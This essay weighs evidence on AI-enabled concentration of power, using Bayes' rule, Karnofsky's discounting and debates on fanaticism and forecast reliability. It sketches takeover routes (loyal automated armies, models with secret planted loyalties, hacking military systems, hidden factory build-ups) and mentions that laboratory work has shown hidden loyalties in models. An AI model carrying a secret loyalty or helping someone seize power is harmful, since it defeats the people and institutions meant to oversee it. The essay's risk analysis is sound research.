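The clearest public test of who controls military AI came in early 2026, when Anthropic and the US Department of War disagreed about how the armed forces could use Claude. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the concentration of power.

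The dispute shows that a government may put heavy pressure on a company that tries to limit how the government uses AI, which fits the scenarios in which a head of state removes obstacles to their power. It also shows a company refusing, which is the kind of check that disappears in those scenarios. The refusal would have been more effective if Anthropic had been the only supplier, because a government can go to a competitor. Competition makes it hard for one company to dominate, but it also makes it easier for an army to get round a company's rules. Short leads between companies are therefore less reassuring for the routes to concentrated power that run through the state.

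Weapons have become more autonomous, but not in the way that a coup would need. In the war in Ukraine, some drones can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilot, although a person has usually chosen the target. These drones do part of the pilot's job, but they can't guard a parliament or arrest a minister. They also still have to be supplied and launched by soldiers, who could refuse an unlawful order.

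AISI's cyber results on practice networks support the hacking route more than any of this does, but those networks are very different from a defended military system. Researchers have demonstrated secret loyalties in the laboratory, but there is no public evidence of one in a deployed military system.

A secret build-up would require factories that run with almost no workers. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. But a robot that fails with one part in 25 still needs people nearby, and sorting parts is one of the easier jobs in making a car. In an essay that Epoch AI summarises, JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that predictions about what advanced AI will build often assume very capable AI and then skip the question of how hard the thing is to build. An analyst whose scenario relies on secret drone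 factories should be able to say which machines those factories would need and who would notice them arriving.

Governments also still depend on people for money. Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue at about $81 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, at their November pace. The US federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year, and all of both companies' revenue would cover only about 3% of that. Even the US, which has the richest AI companies, is therefore still far from being a state that lives mainly off AI and can ignore its taxpayers.

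Nobody yet knows how readily AI systems would help with a seizure of power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document on how the model should behave, instructs it to refuse such requests, but a test would be needed to show whether it does. No standard public test appears to exist.

One reason may be that a good test is hard to design. Plotters might ask which officials are likely to resign over a policy, or for a legal argument for delaying an election. Both requests have innocent uses, and plotters would be unlikely to ask directly for a plan to overthrow the government. Testing the public version of a model also wouldn't be enough, because company insiders may be able to use versions that don't refuse. The grade for this precursor is "unknown" because a guess in either direction would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

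### Market power and missing rivals

Large numbers that sound like evidence of concentration are easy to find. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two-thirds of the computing power used for AI.

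These shares are a good reason for competition authorities to pay attention, but they are weak evidence of a coming coup, because they would probably look the same if the worst result were expensive chips. People overstate this kind of evidence when they list market shares, valuations and billionaires' fortunes without naming any check on power that has stopped working. It is useful to ask what the company could now make a government do, or which official, court or rival can no longer refuse it.

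Market power would become relevant if a supplier used it to leave a single developer in the lead. For example, Nvidia could refuse to sell chips to all but one AI company, or the three cloud companies could stop serving developers that compete with them. Google and Microsoft currently sell Anthropic's Claude through their cloud services, even though it competes with their own AI models. A refusal to deal with rivals would be a precursor to AI power concentration, and it would be hard to hide because the rivals would complain.

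Leaving out competition is the more common error in arguments about exclusive access. The evidence usually stops when one company was ahead. Someone might cite GPT-4's year at the top without mentioning that no model has come close to repeating it. Or they might cite April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was the only model that had taken over AISI's practice company network and Anthropic was limiting access to it. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had taken over the same network. Citing only the April result makes Anthropic's advantage look much more durable than it was.

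## How much the absence of a precedent should lower a probability

Nobody has used AI to seize a country, and no developer has stayed far ahead of its rivals for long. These absences should lower the probability of a catastrophic concentration of power, some much more than others. The more likely we were to have seen an event by now if the catastrophe were on its way, the more its absence should lower the probability.

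### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much an observation should change a probability. It is simplest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

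Suppose the probability of seeing a precedent by now was p if the scenario is coming and q if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for not having seen one is then (1 − p) / (1 − q). If p and q are both close to zero, this ratio is close to 1, and the absence of a precedent barely changes the scenario's probability.

Missing evidence counts more strongly against a claim when there was good reason to expect that evidence. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the common objection that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to geologists in the 1890s, who credited it to their colleague Dugald Bell. But Bell himself argued from missing evidence in 1897. He wrote that if the sea had once covered the land, it should have left traces all over the country, and geologists had found very few. Bell had good reason to expect those traces, though palaeontologists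 had less reason to expect recent fossils of the coelacanth, a fish they thought had been extinct since the age of the dinosaurs until someone caught a live one in 1938.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that, in Bayesian terms, the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly false. If a hypothesis makes some evidence more likely, failing to find that evidence always counts at least a little against the hypothesis. On his account, the saying survives because the effect is often small enough to ignore safely.

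### A worked update

All the probabilities in this illustration are invented. An analyst starts with a 10% probability of a catastrophic concentration of power by 2040, then observes that nobody has a decisive strategic advantage in 2026. The analyst thinks this observation was certain if the catastrophe isn't coming and 97% likely if it is, since most paths to such an advantage would take longer. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.97, which lowers the odds from 0.111 to 0.108 and the probability from 10% to 9.7%.

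The analyst can also consider a precursor, such as one developer leading all others by more than a year at some point before the end of 2026. The analyst gives this a probability of 0.4 if the catastrophe is coming and 0.15 if it isn't. No developer has had such a lead, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.85, or about 0.71. This lowers the same initial 10% estimate to 7.3%, a drop of 2.7 percentage points, which is about ten times the drop from the absence of the catastrophe itself.

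The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers.

| Chance of a long lead by 2026 if the catastrophe is coming | Chance if it isn't | Probability after seeing no long lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 9.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 7.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 6.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 2.5% |

The first column matters most. An analyst who puts 0.4 there can't get below 6.25%, whatever goes in the second column. Someone who thought nearly every path to catastrophe began with one company pulling ahead years in advance would choose 0.8. Someone who worried mainly about a president with an automated army might choose 0.2, because that president doesn't need a lead in AI development. So two people with different scenarios in mind can agree that no long lead has appeared but disagree about how much that should lower the probability.

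The result also depends on the starting probability. With the original 0.4 and 0.15, an analyst who started at 2% would end at 1.4%, and one who started at 30% would end at 23%. Both should become less worried, but the missing lead does little to settle their disagreement.

The calculation also assumes that outsiders would notice a long lead. If a company could hide half of such leads, the chances of seeing one would drop to 0.2 and 0.075, and the probability would fall only to 8.8%. Concealment is a bigger problem for estimating the risk of secret loyalties.

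People can use "the leader is hiding it" to dismiss any absence of evidence, but the claim can also prompt research. Brewer describes a similar dispute over when the Earth's plates began to move. Some geologists argue for a late start because the oldest rocks include no blueschist, which seems to form only where one plate slides under another. Others reply that erosion destroyed it or that a hotter Earth didn't produce it, and geologists can investigate both explanations. Brewer argues that treating the absence as evidence is worthwhile because it prompts this work, even when nobody had much chance of finding the rock. For AI, inspectors could check whether a company's unreleased models are far ahead of its rivals'. The value of such research is a good reason to inspect, but it doesn't justify lowering the probability by more than the likelihood ratio does.

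An analyst also has to count the precursors that have appeared, or the estimate will be too low. For example, AI has begun to speed up AI research in at least one company. An analyst who had given this a probability of 0.9 if the catastrophe is coming and 0.6 if it isn't would get a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise the estimate from 7.3% to 10.5%. Counting only the observed precursors and leaving out the missing ones would make the estimate too high.

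Long lists can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose five precursors are missing, each with a ratio of 0.71. Multiplying the ratios would cut 10% to 1.9%. But if all five would follow from one company pulling ahead, their absence is close to a single piece of evidence, and the right answer stays nearer to 7.3%. Similarly, once the analyst has counted the missing lead, the missing decisive advantage adds almost nothing, because a developer without a long lead was unlikely to have a decisive advantage anyway.

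The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence in 2026, but it would become strong evidence as 2040 approaches. Suppose nobody has a decisive advantage at the end of 2038, and the analyst thinks there was only a 20% chance of this if the catastrophe were coming by 2040. The original 10% should then fall to 2.2%.

The usual mistake is to treat every absence as if it were the 2038 kind. A critic makes it by concluding that the risk of an AI-enabled coup is tiny because nobody has seen one, without estimating how likely one was to have happened by now. Someone could have used the same argument to dismiss any new kind of event the year before it first happened.

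### The same rule for misuse

Nobody appears to have carried out a mass-casualty biological attack with the help of AI either. If the lack of a precedent lowers the probability of a coup, it also lowers the probability of such an attack, and for now it should lower both only slightly.

Suppose that AI good enough to help an attacker has existed for two years, and attacks would come at random at a constant average rate. At a rate of r attacks a year, the probability of no attack in t years is e^(−rt). The probability of two years without an attack would be 82% at a rate of one attack a decade and 98% at one a century. Two years without an attack therefore favour the lower rate by a factor of only 1.2, although the two rates differ tenfold.

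As with coups, we learn more from the steps that come before the catastrophe. The large laboratory trial of novices found no clear benefit from AI. Its statistical power, which is p in the formula for absences, was 36% for detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. A null result therefore had a probability of 64% if AI doubled the odds and about 95% if AI made no difference. The ratio is 0.67, so the trial is weak evidence against a doubling. It is much stronger evidence against a tripling, which it had a 73% chance of detecting, because the ratio is then 0.28.

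Misuse has an advantage here, because a critic can recalculate the 64% from the trial's design and the number of people who finished, while the 0.4 for a developer's lead is an opinion. But the laboratory ratios apply only to claims about how much AI helps with the work, not to the whole path to an attack.

### Waiting for a clear case

If an analyst who estimates the probability at 7.3% waits for better evidence before acting, the first clear case could be a regime that nobody can remove.

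David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a general version of this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes more of the passage, in which he also calls control "not rarely impossible".

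Most technologies become hard to control once companies and customers depend on them. Control would be even harder after an AI-enabled coup, because the people who benefited would also run the courts, the police and the legislature that might have imposed it.

Experience since 1980 has been more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on roughly forty years of managing such risks, finds that regulation has often arrived late and still worked. For example, governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before cleaning them up. But the article counts late regulation as a success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible damage happens first, and lock-in is by definition very hard to reverse. The article also finds that risks are harder to manage when they depend heavily on political responses or when the technology is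 broad and poorly defined, and both conditions apply to AI power concentration.

There may not be a clear first case. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count human disempowerment as permanent once people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way to regain it. They point out that this needn't begin with a disaster, since institutions could gradually hand over more decisions to AI. But they insist that each step needs its own evidence, and that delegation alone doesn't show people have lost the ability to take decisions back.

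Irreversibility is a reason to act at a lower probability, but it doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, so the analyst's estimate should still be 7.3%. It is a much better reason to worry about worldwide lock-in than about a coup in one country. If a junta used AI to take power and fell after two years, many people might suffer, but other countries would be warned. The argument against waiting is therefore strongest for worldwide lock-in, the scenario that sceptics have the best grounds to doubt.

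Collingridge's remedies included keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct. He didn't conclude that societies should ban new technologies until they understand them. On his view, an army that could replace its AI supplier would be safer than one that couldn't, even if nobody yet knew whether the supplier was dangerous. Genus and Stirling complain that writers often cite his dilemma without engaging closely with the rest of his work.

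Nuclear power, which Collingridge thought showed the dilemma most strongly, also shows how far fear can exceed harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that civilian nuclear power has had a remarkably good safety record. About 35 people died soon after the Chernobyl disaster, and projections put later cancer deaths at about 4,000. Pollution from American coal power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Still, engineers built several layers of safety into reactors partly because so many people feared an accident. The good record is therefore weaker evidence that the original danger was small than it would be if reactors had run without those precautions.

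### Predictions that could fail

Someone who argues that proof of a risk will come too late still has to say what evidence would count against their view. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, for failing to do this. It asks for testable predictions about earlier systems, not for an existing hostile superintelligence, and calls a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". It also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of claiming, after each new result, that their theory had always been compatible with it.

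The criticism concerns AI with goals of its own, but it would apply equally to a careless argument about power concentration. If a proponent treats a long lead by one developer as confirmation, and a short lead as a sign that the real lead will come later, no observation could lower their estimate.

Under Bayes' rule, if seeing a long lead would raise an analyst's estimate, seeing none must lower it at least slightly. In the worked example, a lead of over a year would have raised the estimate from 10% to 22.9%, while its absence lowers it to 7.3%. Before looking, the analyst should have put the probability of seeing such a lead at 17.5% (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.15). The average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 10% (0.175 × 22.9% + 0.825 × 7.3%).

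Being hard to test doesn't make a claim false. A probability of 5% for an untested scenario may be reasonable, while 90% would need a very good explanation. Critics should also justify their strong claims. Someone who says that rivals will always catch up should be able to name the length of lead that would change their mind.

Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing AI systems. By that standard, the claim that AI can strengthen an existing regime is fairly plausible, because facial recognition has already helped Chinese authorities suppress protests. Permanent rule over the world is much less plausible by that standard because it has no direct precedent.

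A proponent can answer the criticism by publishing a list of precursors in advance, each with a date and two probabilities. The table gives invented examples, each starting from a 10% probability of the relevant catastrophe by 2040. A proponent of the misuse case should do the same.

| Prediction for the end of 2028 | Chance if the catastrophe is coming | Chance if it isn't | New estimate if it happens | New estimate if it doesn't |
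|---|---|---|---|---|
| A major army fields a large robot force that one official can command without a second approval | 0.4 | 0.1 | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| A leading developer keeps its best model from all outside customers for a year | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.7% | 6.5% |
| A large laboratory trial finds that novices finish significantly more often with AI (for a biological attack) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 16.3% | 5.3% |

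The prediction has to be worded exactly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, so a proponent and a critic could have disagreed about whether a prediction of "about a year's lead" had come true. A prediction of "more than 365 days on this index" would clearly have been wrong.

The predicted date matters just as much. If 2028 passes without the predicted event and the proponent moves the date to 2032, the scenario may still be possible, but the estimate should fall before the new date takes effect. Precursors that are likely whether or not the scenario is, such as "AI models will improve", give a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the proponent never has to change their mind. The full list of predictions also has to stay public, because a proponent could easily make 20 and later mention only the two that came true.

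A warning can prevent what it predicts. If a legislature read about the first example in the table and required two officials to approve every order, the robots would be harder to misuse, and the probability of a coup should drop. The prediction would then fail, but that would be poor evidence that the warning had been foolish.

### Biological uplift as a precedent

Proponents of work on power concentration can point out that biological uplift was once speculative too. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* still found much of the research speculative in 2024, but two years later there were randomised trials, and Anthropic had judged that one of its models had reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds. The early lack of measurements didn't show that the worry about biological uplift was groundless.

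But the measurements have only partly confirmed the original fear, since novices showed clear benefits on written tasks but not in the laboratory. The speculation was useful because it led to experiments that could have supported or contradicted it, but that doesn't make it right. The experiments were also possible because volunteers could use an existing model that answers questions about viruses. Researchers can similarly test whether auditors find loyalties hidden in current models, but they can't test a robot army because nobody has built one.

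One success is also weak evidence of how often speculative fears turn out to be testable, let alone correct. Suppose people had voiced 30 such fears about new technologies, and each had an independent 5% chance of leading to good evidence. There would still be a 79% chance of at least one success to cite. If each had a 50% chance, at least one success would be almost certain. The likelihood ratio between these two cases is less than 1.3, so a single example barely distinguishes them. A proponent who cites biology would make a much stronger case by listing the other fears voiced at the same stage, including those that, like the fear of nuclear power, far exceeded the harm that followed.

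## How much to discount an estimate that rests on argument

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a missing precedent should move a 10% estimate, but must first supply the 10%. For power concentration, that estimate rests mostly on argument about what advanced AI could do and who might use it, and it could easily be ten times too high or too low. Statisticians have a standard way to discount such estimates. With some plausible inputs, the discount puts misuse ahead of concentration, but misuse can lose that lead if the analyst cares about average results or discounts the unmeasured parts of misuse in the same way.

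### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for discounting rough estimates in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was arguing with donors who estimated the good done per dollar by multiplying several guesses. They admitted the result was very rough, but acted on it anyway because it seemed as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky replied that even an unbiased estimate needs adjusting, because people usually know something about how good such options tend to be.

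The website BeerAdvocate adjusted its ratings in this way. It gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66 out of 5, and averaged in the real ones. Under that formula, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and a beer with 100 five-star reviews scores 4.88.

An estimate about a charity or a risk has no review count, so Karnofsky used the likely size of its error instead. Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. Suppose an analyst's expectation before seeing the estimate, called the prior, follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The estimate is e, and its error has standard deviation d.

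adjusted estimate = (m/s² + e/d²) / (1/s² + 1/d²)

The formula averages m and e, giving less weight to the less certain number. The analyst can take the estimate nearly literally if it has almost no error, but should stay close to the prior if the error is very large.

If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a claim of size X whose error is also X shrinks to X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of 100 becomes about 0.01, so bigger claims end up worth less. Karnofsky used this result against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens unimaginable harm unless you hand over a few dollars. The result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error stayed the same size, a bigger claim would still end up worth more.

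Karnofsky also objected to multiplying an estimate that seems too high by 10% or 1% to be cautious. The right discount depends on how noisy the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far the estimate is from the prior, and an arbitrary discount may be far too small.

In a comment on the post, Amodei wrote that he meant his formula to show that literal estimates mislead, and that using it in an actual calculation would be much harder. He also called biological warfare an enormous potential problem, but one that seemed too far in the future for people to do much about beyond basic precautions. Fifteen years later, he worried about it more than any other kind of misuse.

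### An illustration in powers of ten

The numbers in this example are all invented. Projects can differ in value by a factor of ten or more, so the example scores them in powers of ten. A typical project that a funder could support scores 0, a project ten times as valuable scores 1, and one a hundred times as valuable scores 2. The funder's prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of projects should fall between a tenth of the typical value and ten times that value.

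| | Work on misuse | Work on power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1 (10 times typical) | 2 (100 times typical) |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.5 | 2 |
| Weight on the estimate | 80% | 20% |
| Adjusted estimate | 0.8 (about 6 times typical) | 0.4 (about 2.5 times typical) |

The estimated risk from power concentration is ten times that from measured misuse before the discount is applied, but smaller afterwards. This is the best version of the objection to prioritising concentration, because it explains why a well-tested risk can deserve more weight than a larger but untested one.

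The result depends on the size of the errors. Concentration would stay ahead if its error were below about 1.2. An error of 1.2 means roughly a two-in-three chance that the estimate is within a factor of 16 of the truth, and an error of 2 widens that factor to 100. People who disagree about the ranking may be disagreeing about how uncertain the concentration estimate is.

The result also depends on the assumed spread of projects. If the prior had a standard deviation of 2, concentration would come out slightly ahead, because misuse would shrink to 0.94 and concentration only to 1.0. David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, found a similar problem with health charities. He assumed that a charity estimated to save a life for $100 was among the best 5%. A typical charity would then save a life for $4,500 if cost-effectiveness varied by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95% of charities,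 but for $260 if it varied by a factor of 10. Nobody has good data on this spread for work on AI risks.

Combining independent estimates reduces the error. If three unrelated methods each put concentration at 2 with an error of 2, the combined estimate would shrink only to 0.86, which would put it above misuse. But two analyses by the same people, or based on the same forecast of AI progress, are likely to contain the same mistakes. The 80,000 Hours profile and the Forethought report share an author, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between reports by unconnected people.

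A funder should also ask how a risk came to their attention. The highest of many rough estimates tends to be too high, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's adjustment as one proposed remedy. If a funder picked power concentration from a list of 20 speculative risks because its estimate was the highest, that estimate is probably too high, even if nobody tried to inflate it.

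### The average reverses the ranking

The adjusted values of 6 and 2.5 are medians, so the true value is as likely to be above them as below. A funder who wants to do the most good on average needs the mean, which can be much higher. For example, if a project is equally likely to be worth 1 or 100, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10, but the mean is 50.5.

If the base-10 logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve with variance v, and the quantity's median is 10^m, its mean is about 10^(m + 1.15v). After the adjustment, the remaining variance is 0.2 for misuse and 0.8 for concentration. The means are therefore about 11 for misuse and 21 for concentration, so concentration again has the higher estimate.

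This shouldn't reassure anyone who favours concentration. If the funder knew nothing about a project, the prior alone would give it a mean of 14, so it would rank above misuse, which the evidence put at ten times the typical value. Making the concentration estimate noisier would lower its mean towards 14 but never below, so concentration would still rank above misuse however noisy its estimate became. And if the evidence on misuse got noisier, the mean for misuse would *rise* from 11 towards 14.

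These results come from the assumed tail of the bell curve, not from the evidence. Half of the mean estimate for work on power concentration comes from a 2% chance that the work is worth more than about 175 times a typical project. No one has measured that 2%, which follows from the funder's choice of curve. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, argued in the comments that a bell curve in powers of ten is the wrong shape for such extreme cases. Karnofsky thought it was a reasonable approximation.

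A limit on the possible value can reverse the ranking again. If no project can be worth more than 50 times a typical one, misuse leads by about 10 to 9. If the limit is 100, concentration leads by about 12 to 11. Anyone who presents such a ranking should therefore say whether it uses medians or means, and what it assumes about extreme values. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the result comes from the evidence or from the curve.

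### Should small chances of vast harm dominate?

The choice between medians and means reflects a philosophical dispute. Under expected value theory, people should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. A tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss can then outweigh a guaranteed benefit.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. Most people would choose to save the person. "Fanaticism" is the view that however small the probability of winning, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble better than a modest certain benefit. Wilkinson defends it because he thinks rejecting it leads to even stranger conclusions.

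Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to avoid letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide a choice. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability about 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any extra life.

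Beckstead and Thomas think each of the three possible responses has serious drawbacks. Under a *reckless* theory, the whole series of trades is worth making. Under a *timid* theory, at some point a slightly riskier ticket isn't worth taking, however much more life it offers. The third response is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

A limit of 50 times the typical value makes the funder timid. Beckstead and Thomas especially doubt that there is a limit to how *bad* things can get, since another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when many came before it. That counts against capping the harm of a dictatorship that lasts for centuries. A funder has a better reason to cap what a grant can achieve, because money and good researchers can do only so much in a few years.

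One of Wilkinson's main arguments is that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events that they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines this kind of argument. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends it against later objections, including Russell's, but the dispute remains open.

Most decisions about AI-enabled coups don't depend on how we treat tiny probabilities, because the probabilities involved aren't tiny. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that people reasonably wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of death. A programme that cut the risk of a coup from 5% to 4.9% would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing one. Tiny probabilities matter when someone argues that even a remote chance of permanent world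 rule outweighs everything else because so many people might live in the future. A funder who distrusts that reasoning can leave out the far future and see whether the work still looks worthwhile.

### The chance that an argument is flawed

An argument gives the probability of an event only if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

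P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure.

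The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large biomedical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from two leading journals, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. An argument can also fail because its background theory is wrong or its model leaves out something important. Both problems are probably more common in arguments about future politics than in physics calculations.

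The correction matters most for very confident conclusions. Suppose a critic argues that the chance of an AI-enabled coup is one in 10,000. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 2% chance of a coup if it is, the overall probability is about 0.2%, or 20 times what the critic claimed. A proponent's high estimate should fall for the same reason. If a proponent argues for 20%, but there is a 50% chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% chance of a coup if it is, the overall probability is 10.5%.

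This method can discount much less than Karnofsky's. If an argument implies a million times the usual value, a 99% chance that it is flawed still leaves an expected value at least 10,000 times the usual. Karnofsky objected to Ord's approach because a 99% chance of error sounds cautious but may not be nearly cautious enough. His warning is most relevant to estimates of how much harm an event would do, since they have no obvious upper limit. For probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, Ord and colleagues' formula is usually simpler and safer.

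Neither adjustment may be enough for someone about to act. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should be more hesitant to act on shakier reasoning, even after they have adjusted the probability. That is sensible when an action would be hard to undo, but an analyst who always does this may count the same doubt twice, once in the probability and again in the decision.

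### Chains and alternative routes

The chance that every claim in a scenario is true is the product of their probabilities, if each probability is estimated assuming the earlier claims are true. If each of the six claims in the Project Prometheus story had a 60% chance of being true, the whole story would have a 4.7% chance.

People often multiply the probabilities of claims they have judged separately, when they should judge each claim assuming the earlier ones are true. A leader who already has obedient AI workers, for example, can more easily plant a secret loyalty, so the first event makes the second more likely. If the first claim had a 60% chance and each of the five later ones had an 80% chance given those before it, the whole story would have about a 20% chance.

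A bigger mistake is to multiply the probabilities of the steps in one scenario and treat the result as the probability of the whole risk. Flawed command structures, secret loyalties, hacking and a secret build-up are alternative routes to a coup, and only one of them has to work. If each had a 4.7% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one working would be about 17%. Proponents can overstate the risk by adding up routes that depend on the same thing. If all four needed one breakthrough that had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one working would be about 9%.

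An estimate is suspect if it changes when someone only rewords the scenario. For example, the estimated risk might fall when a critic splits "the weapons obey him" into three required steps, or rise when a proponent splits hacking into three alternative routes. In both cases, the estimate changed because of the wording rather than any new evidence.

Uncertainty about each step in an argument can also make a simple average of the risk misleading, Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. He multiplied uncertain probabilities for the steps to a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, which is a different danger from a human takeover. When the probabilities are uncertain by factors of ten or more, most combinations give a low risk and a few give a very high one. His best estimate was about 1.6%, and he concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

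Commenters on *Dissolving AI risk*, a forum version of the essay, disputed the choice of average. If an analyst thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the simple average is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to the high figure, is about 9%. The geometric mean can be a reasonable way to combine forecasts from different people. But for one analyst who is unsure which figure is right, the probability of the catastrophe is 25.5%. A lower average may describe the typical case better, but it understates the contribution of the 50% possibility, which accounts for most of the risk.

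### Doubts about the probabilities themselves

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using any of these numbers in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by citing the frequency of similar past events, as car insurers do, by using a trusted model, as astronomers do for asteroids, or by relying on personal judgement. Human extinction from AI has no close precedents and no accepted model, so only personal judgement is left.

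Those judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. The median estimate among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave a figure close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell with confidence which is better. But the number is so large partly because the test mixes rare events with common ones. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happened, that would be fairly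 good evidence of exaggeration, because if the true chances were 1%, at least one would happen about 95% of the time.

They also doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to events unlike anything in the past, which is harder to answer. The doubt is strongest for human extinction and permanent world rule. Coups have happened many times, so historians can say something about how often they succeed and why soldiers go along with them, but not about how robots would change this.

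A commenter on the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim. They answer that governments need a public justification before they limit people's freedom, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That is a good principle for a policy adviser considering a ban, but it is little help to a charity deciding whether to pay for research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision makers.

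### Evidence for extraordinary claims

The philosopher David Thorstad wants proponents of large long-term risks to offer better evidence. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) criticises people who answer doubts about a strong claim by giving it a 1% chance and pointing out that 1% of an enormous stake is still enormous. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes. His example is a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, which he would give a probability below 10^(-100). Most detailed stories about the distant future must be very unlikely, because they contradict each other.

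Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers he criticises, replied that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. He added that an inconclusive argument can still leave a probability large enough to matter, and that he finds the carol scenario much less credible than the claims in dispute. Chappell is right that a doubtful claim may deserve attention, but the 1% still needs justification.

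The less probable a claim is at the start, the more evidence it needs. Raising a probability from one in 10,000 to 10% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,100, while raising it from 5% to 10% takes a ratio of about 2.1. The claim that a leader could use AI to stay in power starts with a fairly high probability, because leaders have used many other technologies for that purpose. The claim that one group could rule the whole world for a very long time starts much lower, so it needs far more evidence.

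Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics: (Part 6: Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence)*, describes a similar leap. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that bad monetary policy had cost Japan trillions of dollars, and he took the growth that followed a change of policy as confirmation. Even Scott Sumner, an economist whose views Yudkowsky relied on, agreed that the old policy had hurt growth but thought the figure was too high.

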